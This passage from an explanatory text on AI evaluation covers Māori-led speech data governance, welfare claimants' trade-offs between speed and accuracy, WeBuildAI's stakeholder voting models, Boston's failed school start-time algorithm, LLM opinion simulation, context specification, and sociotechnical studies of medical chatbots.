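The project owed its funding and its data partly to this history. Keoni Mahelona, who helped lead the project, writes in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) that the money for the speech research came from a Māori claim to radio spectrum under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Mahelona also describes the archive as the product of 30 years of trust and accountability.

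Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and recorded them reading phrases aloud, as NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* recounts. It then opened the recording to everyone, and in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, or more than 300 hours of speech. The average was about 80 phrases and seven minutes per person, but some people recorded far more. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) describes a contest between community groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, for a $5,000 prize. One educator, Te Mihinga Komen, recorded 4,000 phrases alone. She recalled Te Hiku's promise to contributors: "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

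Te Hiku put this promise into practice by collecting the recordings under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, which restricts their use to the benefit of the Māori people. An ordinary open licence would have let any company build a product from the recordings and sell it back to the people who had made them. The restriction also prevents outside researchers from freely reusing the data, but without it, people with good reason to distrust outsiders might have contributed far less.

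The history also changed what counted as a good system:

- **Whose speech it recognises.** Te Hiku wanted to transcribe native speakers in old recordings, so a high average score on modern learners would not have been enough. A sound archive has since been testing the tool on regional dialects, chants, songs and recordings of varying quality, according to the University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024).
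- **How people actually talk.** The recogniser's accuracy is 92% for Māori but 82% for bilingual speech, so a single figure for Māori would hide a weakness.
- **What it does to the language.** Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, aims to restore the language's native sound and limit the influence of English, as the UN telecommunications agency ITU reports. By this standard, an app that accepted English-sounding vowels would be worse even if learners preferred it.
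- **Who controls it.** A more accurate recogniser that required handing the recordings to a foreign company could still be the wrong choice.

The ten-day campaign is good evidence that people will contribute data to an organisation they trust. It is weaker evidence that other communities could do the same, since few have a popular radio station and an archive that took decades to build. The project also had government support. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reports a $13 million government investment in Te Hiku's language platform, announced in 2019.

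Māori organisations have continued to make different choices. Keegan, who developed a synthetic Māori voice, decided not to release it publicly (*Māori text to speech model spurns big techs values*, 2026). He believes that three iwi (tribes), not the university, should be its guardians, and is discussing this with them. The Māori language commission has worked with Google on how Google Maps pronounces place names (Tukaki, 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*). Other Māori experts have warned that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections (Husband, 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0*). A partnership announced in August aims to base AI on tikanga, or Māori custom (Tukaki, 2026, *Māori-Led AI*).

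### Misusing culture and history

An easy mistake is to reduce a culture to a list of traits, such as "Indians care about caste" or "Māori want guardianship." Such lists go out of date and hide differences within the group. In Qadri and colleagues' workshops, a Pakistani participant said one image looked like the country in the 1970s. Another said she would expect women in a bazaar to wear traditional clothes, although she might wear a crop top elsewhere. Analysts can reduce this risk by recording who made each claim about a culture, when, and about which place, and by asking other members of the group whether it is true of them.

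A second mistake is to treat one person as speaking for a whole community. A workshop participant remarked that ambassadors would want flattering pictures of Pakistan, while his own group wanted the stray cats left in. Two other participants described different ways of celebrating the festival of Nauroz, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. Analysts should look for people who are likely to disagree with the first person they asked, and report the disagreement. But even a survey that captures the range of opinion cannot replace the consent of whoever has the authority to decide. An iwi, for example, may have the right to decide what happens to a recording even if some of its members would decide otherwise.

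People can also use history to argue against any change. If a hospital rejects every model that uses records reflecting discrimination, its doctors and managers still have to choose patients by some method, and their methods have a history too. The care management score improved greatly after its makers changed the target, and Te Hiku used technology to help preserve its language, though the same technology could have harmed it. For each past harm, the analyst can ask what caused it, whether that cause is still present, and what would have to change for the tool to be acceptable.

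Sometimes the tool should not go ahead. If the agency has the same powers and incentives as before, and people still cannot challenge its decisions, better data will not remove the danger. A promise to behave differently is weak evidence against a long record, but an independent appeals body or a contract that lets the community withdraw its data would be a real change.

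## Finding out what each group wants

A team can use history to anticipate what people may fear from a tool, but it has to ask them what they would accept now. Their answers mix requests, needs and refusals. For example, a woman applying for housing benefit may ask for a faster decision because she needs money before the rent is due. An advance payment would also meet that need, but a team that hears only the request may spend its whole budget on speed. She may also refuse to let software accuse her of fraud before a person has heard her side, however fast the service becomes. If the team mistakes this refusal for a strong preference, it may try to win her agreement with an even faster decision, which she will turn down.

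Asking "What would that let you do?" reveals the need behind a request. Asking "What would make you reject this even if everything else worked?" reveals what people would refuse to accept. Some people overstate their refusals to strengthen their position, and others don't discover theirs until they see a concrete case, so it is worth asking again once there is something to show them.

### Four ways of asking

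| Method | What it can reveal | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons, needs, refusals, and concerns the analyst had not thought of | An hour or so per person, and longer to analyse | People may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and a few interviews cannot show how common a view is |
| Workshops | How views change when people hear each other, and where groups disagree | Several hours of everyone's time, and a skilled facilitator | Confident or senior people dominate, and people without free time stay away |
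| Surveys with trade-offs | How much of one thing people would give up for another, and how groups differ | Little per answer, but many respondents and careful wording | Every answer looks like a price, even when the person would refuse any price |
| Paired choices | How much weight a person gives to several factors at once | Dozens of questions per person | People can weigh only the factors on offer, and their first answers may be inconsistent |

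Interviews should come before surveys, because a survey can cover only concerns that somebody has already thought of. Trade-offs or paired choices can then measure how much each concern matters and to whom, and participants can discuss the results in a workshop. Workshop decisions can also serve directly as inputs to an algorithm. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a budget among projects, a committee of citizens defines the fields in which projects should have an impact. An online vote then sets the weight of each field and the share of the budget left to individual votes.

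### What benefit claimants would trade for speed

Welfare agencies use AI mainly to decide claims faster, at the risk of wrongly refusing more people. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and UK how they would balance speed against that risk (*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*).

In the first two studies, respondents used a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI) to choose between a public servant and an AI program that was faster but made more wrongful refusals. About half answered for themselves. The rest predicted how the other group would answer, with claimants predicting for non-claimants and vice versa. In the UK study, which concerned a real benefit, Universal Credit, those predicting earned 3p for each answer within five points of the other group's average.

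| | US study | UK study |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 987, of whom 20% were claimants | 1,462, of whom 48% were claimants |
| Wait with a public servant | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Time saved by the AI | 1–6 weeks | 0–3 weeks |
| Additional wrongful refusals | 5–30% | 0–20% |
| Increase in refusals that one week saved would offset, on average | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much less claimants favoured the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
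| Claimants' error in predicting non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (could be chance) |
| Non-claimants' error in predicting claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |

The gaps between the groups are about 6 points on a 100-point scale, which is small compared with the differences between individuals. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, UK answers averaged 45.4, slightly in favour of the human, with a standard deviation of 28.7. Whether someone claims benefits is therefore a poor guide to that person's view. But the gap appeared in both countries, and an overall average hides it. If a fifth of the population are claimants, as in the US sample, that average lies only about 1 point from the non-claimants' view and almost 5 points from the claimants'.

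Non-claimants thought claimants were more willing to accept AI than claimants actually were, even when paid to guess accurately. In the UK, non-claimants who had received other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon were not noticeably better at predicting claimants' views. Anyone who consults a stand-in for claimants may therefore be misled, and a well-meaning official who tries to imagine their view may make the same mistake.

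The UK study also told some respondents that a claimant could appeal to a human. They believed this, but the information had no statistically significant effect on their preference between the AI and the public servant (p = 0.21). The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary for the public, says that the information slightly increased trust in AI, which is more than the article reports. An appeal can still correct a wrongful refusal, whether or not it makes the system more popular. Respondents also read only one line about a hypothetical appeal, which is very different from winning a real one.

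The third study partly departs from this pattern. In it, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between AI programs in 30 pairs. Cutting a program's wait by 50% made claimants 11 percentage points more likely to choose it and non-claimants 19 points more likely, so claimants cared less about speed. But they did not care more about accuracy. Raising the rate of wrongful refusals by half made claimants 58 points less likely to choose a program and non-claimants 64 points less likely.

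Predictions were also less one-sided. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about speed (by 8.2 points) and accuracy (by 4.9). Claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed about right, but underestimated their concern for accuracy by 8.0 points. Dong and colleagues regard the third study as supporting the first two. It supports the finding that the groups differ, but gives weaker support to the idea that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. Because both options were AI, the study could not test whether claimants are more averse to AI itself.

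The exchange rates are also ambiguous, because "5% more false rejections" could mean five more refusals per hundred applicants, or 105 refusals where there used to be 100. The third study avoided this by stating the resulting rate. Its respondents accepted about 0.2% more wrongful refusals for each 1% cut in the wait. The earlier rates are similar if a week is converted to a share of the wait, since it is an eighth of the American wait and a quarter of the British one. Respondents may have judged the time saved as a share of the total, so an agency should not apply "5 points a week" to a benefit with a different waiting time.

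These surveys were cheap, with basic payments to all 3,249 respondents totalling about £5,400. But they reached only members of an online panel, and the UK study counted as claimants only people who were receiving Universal Credit, so someone whom the system had wrongly refused would have counted as a non-claimant. The surveys also cannot explain why claimants were warier. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about something else that non-claimants fail to recognise, and finding out what it is would take interviews.

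An average exchange rate also hides refusals. A respondent who answered 0 to all 36 American trade-offs may have meant that no gain in speed would be enough. In the average, those answers count as a strong preference that other people's enthusiasm can offset. An analyst can count such respondents separately and ask them why.

### WeBuildAI: letting models of people vote

Paired choices can also produce the decision rule itself. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and other donors offer surplus food, the charity's dispatchers choose an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and volunteers drive it there. A dispatcher might place over 100 donations on a busy day and tended to choose what was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The staff did not know how to balance sending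 food to poorer areas against the longer drives this could mean for volunteers.

The researchers recruited 23 participants from four groups: donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff. Over a year, they went through the following steps.

1. **Choose the factors.** These came from interviews for an earlier study, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. They included travel time, the poverty rate of the area, the size of the organisation and the weeks since its last donation.
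2. **Choose between pairs.** Each participant saw 40–50 pairs of imaginary recipients and decided which should get the food. Software worked out how much weight the person gave to each factor.
3. **Write a rule.** Participants could also assign points to each factor by hand and test the result on a few pairs. Thirteen then answered 50–100 more pairs to update the first model.
4. **Pick a model.** Fifteen participants compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the one that had learned from their choices, and five the one they had written.
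5. **Vote.** For every donation, each person's model ranks all possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings.
6. **Decide.** A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with an explanation and each group's average ranking, and makes the final choice.

The learned models are simple. Each gives a recipient the score

score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × weeks since last donation + …

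where the weights w differ from person to person. The method assumes that people choose the higher score with some random error. On 50 new pairs, the learned models matched their owners' choices 83% of the time on average and the handwritten rules 78%, although one volunteer's learned model managed only 56%. An earlier description of the project, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), had put the accuracy at roughly 90%. It also warned that people who are poorly informed or in a hurry may produce poor models.

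The vote uses the Borda rule. If there are m recipients, each model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0. All but one participant wanted some groups to count for more than others. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%.

Suppose only staff and recipient organisations vote. Staff rank pantry A first, B second and C third, while recipient organisations rank them B, C, A. A gets 2 × 46 = 92 points, B gets 46 + 2 × 24 = 94, and C gets 24. B wins even though the larger bloc prefers A. The rule favours options that most people find tolerable. But last place earns 0 points whether the voter mildly dislikes an option or would never accept it, so refusals need separate treatment here too.

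The researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations. The results in *WeBuildAI* compare it with what the dispatchers had actually done:

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
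| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. It is less clear that participation caused these improvements. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower inequality of 32, although it did not favour poorer areas. The study did not compare the voting models with an algorithm that the charity's managers designed alone, which might also have done better than overworked dispatchers. The charity had also not yet used the system on real donations.

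The process taught the staff that some volunteers cared as much about recipients' needs as about short drives. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, and one employee reflected that she had probably been hearing only from those who complained. Employees also found that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour larger or mid-sized organisations. All participants said that involving several groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

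People's answers also depended on how they were asked. One member of staff favoured poor areas when she wrote her rule, but when she chose between pairs, she thought of real deliveries and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model based on her choices because she found it more practical, while the director of a shelter preferred his handwritten rule because he thought policy should follow principles. Neither method is the true measure of what people want, so if the two disagree, the analyst can show the person both results and ask which one they stand by.

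The people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who also knew nothing about the delivery process, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. This is a serious gap, because the claimant study suggests that such stand-ins can be wrong even when they try hard. All but one participant was white, and eight participants dropped out after the first sessions. Three employees shared 46 of the 100 votes and eight recipient representatives shared 24, so each employee had about five times as many votes as each representative.

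*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same kind of vote for governing AI systems assembled from many people's models, but does not test it.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's school district consulted far more people than the Pittsburgh researchers did and still misjudged what they would accept. In 2017 it held a contest to redesign its bus system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The team's algorithm planned the routes and proposed new school start times. The district wanted teenagers to start later, young children to be home earlier, and the buses to cost less. It also wanted to share the desirable start times more fairly. White students had been the only major racial or ethnic group whose most common start time was between 8 and 9 a.m., and only 39% of them started then. Under the plan, about 54% of each major group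 would.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), about 10,000 students, relatives and staff took part in the consultation, which included 17 community meetings. But the district had not made clear how the changes would affect each family's day, and families could not try out the model. In December they saw the new times and learned that 84% of schools would change theirs.

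WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that one school in Dorchester would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Parents objected that earlier dismissals would mean paying for after-school care (GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017)). A father says in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* that a 2 o'clock finish would have made it very hard for his wife to go back to work. More than 8,000 people signed a petition.

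The superintendent withdrew the new bell times on 22 December, about two weeks after families first saw them. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the new bus routes, which saved $3–5 million a year, but gave up the fairer timetable and up to $15 million in further savings.

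Many parents may have sincerely supported later starts for teenagers when asked in general terms. But they needed a school day that fitted around work and child care, and some would not accept a 7:15 start for a small child on any terms. The team could not have learned this from a meeting about principles. They probably would have learned it by showing each family a draft timetable for its own school, and could then have set the algorithm to avoid large changes. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, participants judged specific cases from the start.

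The contrast is limited because Pittsburgh's system was not yet in use, so nobody had lost anything, whereas Boston's plan rearranged thousands of people's mornings at once. The Regulatory Review considers it probably inevitable that people who lose from such a change will object, however well officials explain it. The MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier areas, but the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households had less flexibility to adjust. A timetable that was equal across racial groups could still be harder on people who cannot change their working hours, so the protest should not be dismissed as privileged parents defending their advantages.

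### Asking a language model instead

A language model can simulate a thousand benefit claimants in an afternoon, but their answers may not resemble those of real claimants. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose three inexpensive checks to run before paying for a full comparison with people. They tried the checks on a content moderation task in which models answered as men or women and rated how harmful various claims would be to certain groups.

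- **Logical consistency.** A model's "average" opinion should lie between the opinions it gives to the groups. If its women rate a claim 5 and its men rate it 3, an average of 6 is impossible. In symbols, average = q × men + (1 − q) × women, for some q between 0 and 1. One model, Mistral-Large, failed this test on all four divisive topics.
- **Stability.** The same prompt should give similar results after a minor update. Between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by about two points on the rating scale.
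- **Agreement with what is already known.** Men and women should differ over claims about abortion but not over "A circle is round." GPT-3.5 produced differences on both, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 produced no significant difference on either.

None of the models passed all the checks. They date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. But an analyst can easily repeat the checks with whatever model they have.

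In a more recent study, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare combinations of policies for reducing harms such as political manipulation. The 31 possible measures can be combined in over two billion ways (2³¹), too many for a panel of people to rate. The researchers therefore adjusted their instructions to OpenAI's o3-mini until its ratings of short scenarios resembled those of members of the public. On 18 further scenarios rated by 109 people, the correlation between the model's ratings and the average human rating was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility.

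These correlations are high enough for a rough first ranking. Squared, they show that the model accounts for about 63% of the variation in human ratings of severity but only 38% for plausibility. The model also reproduces an average of ratings from people who disagree. In the larger set of scenarios used to develop it, agreement between individual raters was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Barnett and colleagues stress that the ratings measure how harmful people think something is, which may differ from the harm it does.

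Better models may close these gaps, but one objection would remain. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government that has a duty to consult a community cannot meet it by asking a model what the community would say. Even if the model predicted the answer perfectly, the community would have no way to correct the record or hold anyone to account. Neuman calls such a substitute "technocratic ventriloquism". The objection seems right wherever a duty to consult exists, but it has less force when a team only wants to find out whether a survey question is confusing.

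Neuman also distinguishes levels of imitation. A model may copy a group's vocabulary, match its average survey answers, or reproduce how its members make trade-offs and disagree with each other. Only the last would justify treating the model as a serious simulation of how they judge. An analyst could test for it by giving a model the trade-offs from the claimant study and checking whether it reproduces both the 6-point gap and the spread of answers.

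Simulated respondents can be useful early in a project, because the alternative is often a guess by the project team. They can reveal ambiguous questions, suggest objections and indicate where groups might clash before anyone spends money on recruitment. For example, *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used a model to invent stakeholders for three AI systems and judge risks from each one's position. At least two stakeholders disagreed on 66% of the risks of a fraud-detection system, 56% of those of a self-driving vehicle and 21% of those of a medical diagnosis assistant. The stakeholders and their answers were all synthetic, so these figures don't measure how much real people disagree, but the simulated disagreements can suggest what to ask real people about.

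A team can reasonably spend a day simulating a group's concerns before the first interview, as long as it does not treat the output as testimony and drops any concern that real members of the group do not recognise.

### When people want incompatible things

Good elicitation often ends with a clear disagreement, which the analyst should describe so that decision-makers cannot overlook it. Averaging the groups' answers hides the disagreement. For example, suppose non-claimants rate an AI system 52 out of 100, claimants rate it 46, and a fifth of the population are claimants. The average is 50.8, which a press release could call majority support, although the people whose payments depend on the system lean against it. The report should give each group's result separately, with the number of people asked and the spread of their answers, because members of a group disagree too.

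Combining the groups into one score requires weights, and these can settle the outcome. Barnett and colleagues scored each set of policies as

score = a × harm avoided − b × cost + c × public support

With equal weights, the best sets contained only one or two measures. When only avoided harm counted, they contained 11 on average, including some that experts considered legally or technically impossible. An analyst who uses such a score should show how the result changes with the weights and say who chose them.

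Barnett and colleagues recommend excluding impossible options before calculating any score, because otherwise a large enough benefit can outweigh the impossibility. Analysts should treat a group's refusals similarly. If claimants will not accept an accusation of fraud without a human hearing, the analyst should first look for designs that include one. If no design respects every group's refusals, the analyst should say so in the report. The decision-maker may still override a refusal, but should have to do so openly and give a reason.

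A report of this kind for Boston might have contained a table like the one below. The last column lists questions the district could have asked before it published the times.

| Group | What the new times offered | What they cost | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students | More sleep | Less time for jobs and activities after school | Which would you give up? |
| Families with young children | Children home before dark | Very early mornings and more paid care | What is the earliest start you could manage? |
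| Low-income households | A fairer share of good start times | A new routine that inflexible jobs might not allow | Could you change your working hours, and what would happen if you couldn't? |
| The school district | Up to $15 million in savings | Trust, if families felt ambushed | How much of the savings would you spend on after-school care? |

The school committee had to settle a conflict between making the timetable fairer and keeping it stable. The algorithm could have produced some versions that were fairer and others that were more stable, and families could have compared them before the committee voted.

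## Turning people's concerns into things an evaluation can measure

What people say in interviews and workshops can rarely be measured directly. A recruiter whose employer has bought software to rank job applicants may say, "We've stopped thinking about whom to invite." To test this claim, an analyst has to decide what it means and what would count as evidence.

The analyst first names and defines the property behind the concern, such as over-reliance on hiring software, defined as accepting its recommendation when it is wrong. Researchers call such a property a construct if nobody can observe it directly. The analyst then chooses indicators, which are observable quantities that should change when the construct does, such as the share of bad recommendations that recruiters accept. Each indicator also needs a source of evidence. For example, experienced recruiters could reassess a sample of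 past applications without seeing the software's ranking.

A poor indicator can spoil the whole chain, as when the American care management score used cost to stand for need. For over-reliance, the obvious indicator is how often recruiters override the software, because a computer can count overrides. But the count doesn't distinguish good judgement from bad. Two error rates do:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

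under-reliance = sound recommendations rejected / all sound recommendations

Suppose the software is wrong about 150 of 1,000 applicants, and two teams each override it 150 times. If the first team overrides only the 150 wrong recommendations, its over-reliance and under-reliance rates are both zero. If the second team overrides at random, on average it accepts 85% of the wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and overrides 15% of the correct ones (under-reliance).

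*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two long-established checks on a set of indicators. Indicators of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with indicators of something else (discriminant validity). If recruiters who miss errors also tend to read the software's summary before the application, that is some evidence that the two indicators measure the same construct. If both correlate more strongly with the number of applications per day than with each other, they may only measure how busy the recruiters are.

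A developer can collect some evidence without users, for example by running hiring software on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. But whether a recruiter with 200 applications and one free afternoon looks beyond the ten highest-scoring ones depends on the workload and on what the manager expects, so evidence about this has to come from the workplace.

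### Context specification

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for turning concerns into constructs before anyone chooses a metric. It argues that without this procedure, evaluators may credit or blame the model for effects of the workflow, or rely on proxies that drift away from what they are meant to measure.

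The team first gathers its inputs: who is involved, what the system is for, how else people might use it, the constraints and norms of the workplace, existing documents and logs, and the relevant regulations. It then carries out three activities.

1. **Elicitation.** The team interviews people, runs workshops or surveys, and reads documents. A language model can summarise policies and suggest topics, but incentives, workarounds and time pressure usually emerge only in direct contact with people.
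2. **Systematisation.** The team groups and filters the concerns and turns them into constructs. The definitions have to be neutral and precise enough for different readers to interpret a result in the same way.
3. **Preliminary operationalisation.** The team describes how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcome people worry about, which Holmes and colleagues call a linking mechanism. It then looks for indicators along that path.

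The result is a context brief that lists the stakeholders, the decisions the evaluation should inform, the constructs and their candidate indicators, and the linking mechanisms. It also records what is still uncertain, and whether computer tests could settle it or whether that would require observing the workplace.

The example is a hypothetical publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that is hiring rail operations controllers for 20 regions. The job is safety-critical, many people apply, and HR staff are short of time. A supplier's software ranks the applicants and predicts how well they would do, and a chatbot answers questions about them. The concerns and constructs below come from the example, while the last two columns are illustrative.

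| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" | Productivity | Staff time per application, including overrides | Timing the work in the HR office |
| Are employees relying on the tool too much and losing skills? | Over-reliance | Share of wrong recommendations accepted | Reassessing a sample of real decisions |
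| Does the tool shift liability to front-line workers? | Accountability | Who has to explain a bad hire, and whether that person could have overruled the ranking | Interviews and incident records |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for equally qualified groups | Tests of the model, and records of whom HR invites |

The sample brief suggests that hurried staff may trust whoever is at the top of the ranking, and that a chatbot's summary may influence their view of an applicant. The ranking may also overlook skill at managing disruption, which a controller needs. The open questions include how often staff override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records these overrides.

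The records matter because overrides can take up much of the time the tool saves. Suppose the tool saves 10 minutes on each of 1,000 applications, or 10,000 minutes in total. Staff override it in 150 cases, and each override takes 45 minutes because someone has to reread the application, consult a colleague and write a justification. The overrides then take 6,750 minutes, about two-thirds of the time saved.

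time saved = 1,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

time spent on overrides = 150 × 45 minutes = 6,750 minutes, or about 112 hours

net gain = 3,250 minutes, or about 54 hours

The supplier could truthfully advertise the first figure, although the operator keeps only a third of it. The second figure is known because the manager asks about the rework on behalf of the HR staff who do it. Without that question, nobody would have had a reason to time the overrides, and the 112 hours might have looked like slow work. At 222 overrides, the tool would save no time.

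The operator could recover all 112 hours if staff stopped overriding the ranking, but over-reliance would then be as bad as it could be. If the evaluation measured only productivity, the operator would score better by making over-reliance worse, so the evaluation has to report both.

Rejected applicants can't learn from either figure whether anyone read their applications. The example's stakeholder list includes applicants, but its sample brief lists only HR screeners, the hiring manager and an operations representative. An analyst can therefore identify a group and still leave it out of the brief.

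Nobody has yet tested the method in a real deployment. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothetical case cannot reproduce an organisation's politics, that many organisations lack the necessary skills, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. Nobody knows how long a brief takes to write or whether two teams would define the same constructs.

### From the brief to a full evaluation

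Context specification is the first stage of a longer cycle. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), which all three designers of context specification co-wrote, sets out six stages and illustrates them with a classroom chatbot.

| Stage | What evaluators do | In the classroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Define what matters to stakeholders | Schools worry that teachers and students will defer to the chatbot |
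| Identify | Choose methods and test scenarios | Plan how to observe changes in the way teachers review material |
| Represent | Run trials with varied participants | Enrol teachers from different schools, with different experience of AI |
| Compare | Link the observations to the constructs | See how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against the learning outcomes |
| Learn | Interpret the findings with stakeholders | Discuss what teachers should do differently |
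| Extend | Monitor use and revise the constructs | Follow reliance and learning from the district down to the individual |

The trials should include people who don't use AI, and the analysis can give their answers extra weight. Suppose 40% of teachers avoid the chatbot but only 10% of the volunteers do. To represent all teachers, each non-user's answers would have to count six times as much as a user's. A few unusual non-users could then distort the result, so it is better to recruit more non-users.

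How often a teacher checks quizzes is by itself a weak indicator of over-reliance, because a teacher who has found the quizzes reliable has good reason to check fewer. Evaluators could add some quizzes with known errors and count how many of the errors teachers catch.

Schwartz and colleagues concede that their cycle is slower and more expensive than automated tests, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. They report no completed cycle, so its benefits are as untested as the brief's.

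Organisations that define their own constructs also can't easily compare results. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) propose a standard worksheet with six entries: the use case, the sector, direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, expected impacts, and metrics. They used it with 17 experts from the US financial sector, who supplied six use cases, such as drafting credit memos and supporting call-centre staff.

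Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 expanded these into 107 test scenarios in three rounds. It first wrote titles and short descriptions, then added users, benefits, risks and metrics, and finally added a story and an objective for the testers. Two researchers checked all the output, and the team adjusted its instructions to the model between attempts.

A context brief starts from the worries of people in one workplace, while the scenario method starts from a type of use and produces tests that many organisations could share. The scenario method covers far more situations than a few interviews could, but involves less contact with the people affected. The worksheet gives loan applicants as an example of indirect users, but the experts came from financial institutions and an industry-led non-profit, and they described only internal use cases. Choong and colleagues have not yet formally tested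 their criteria for when a scenario is ready to use.

Neither method can measure an outcome that nobody reports back. Banks file reports of suspicious transactions, for example, but these reports are hard to link to what the police later achieve. An evaluation can show that AI helps a bank write reports faster without showing that the reports help catch anyone.

### Models with no single context of use

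The rail operator at least knows who will use its software and for what. The developer of a general-purpose language model does not, since the same model may screen applicants, write poems and advise patients. For such systems, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, distinguish three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more of the context:

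- **Capability:** what the system and its components do when tested in isolation.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use the system, and how it affects them.
- **Systemic impact:** effects on a larger whole, such as a hospital, the economy or the natural environment.

For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a model states falsehoods. Researchers need experiments with people to measure whether readers believe them, because that depends on who the readers are and whether the application labels its output clearly. A third kind of study can examine whether public trust in the media declines, which depends on wider conditions such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. Researchers can run all three kinds at the same time. When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing safety evaluations in October 2023, they found few of the second and third kinds.

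A randomised study shows how much the first layer can miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

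When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

The transcripts help explain the loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but participants often left it out of their answers. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results well. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' scores correlated only weakly.

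The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and participants had to imagine the symptoms. But the way people describe a problem has also affected the advice of a newer product. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the system advised people to seek care within 24–48 hours in more than half of the emergencies where they should have gone straight to hospital. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

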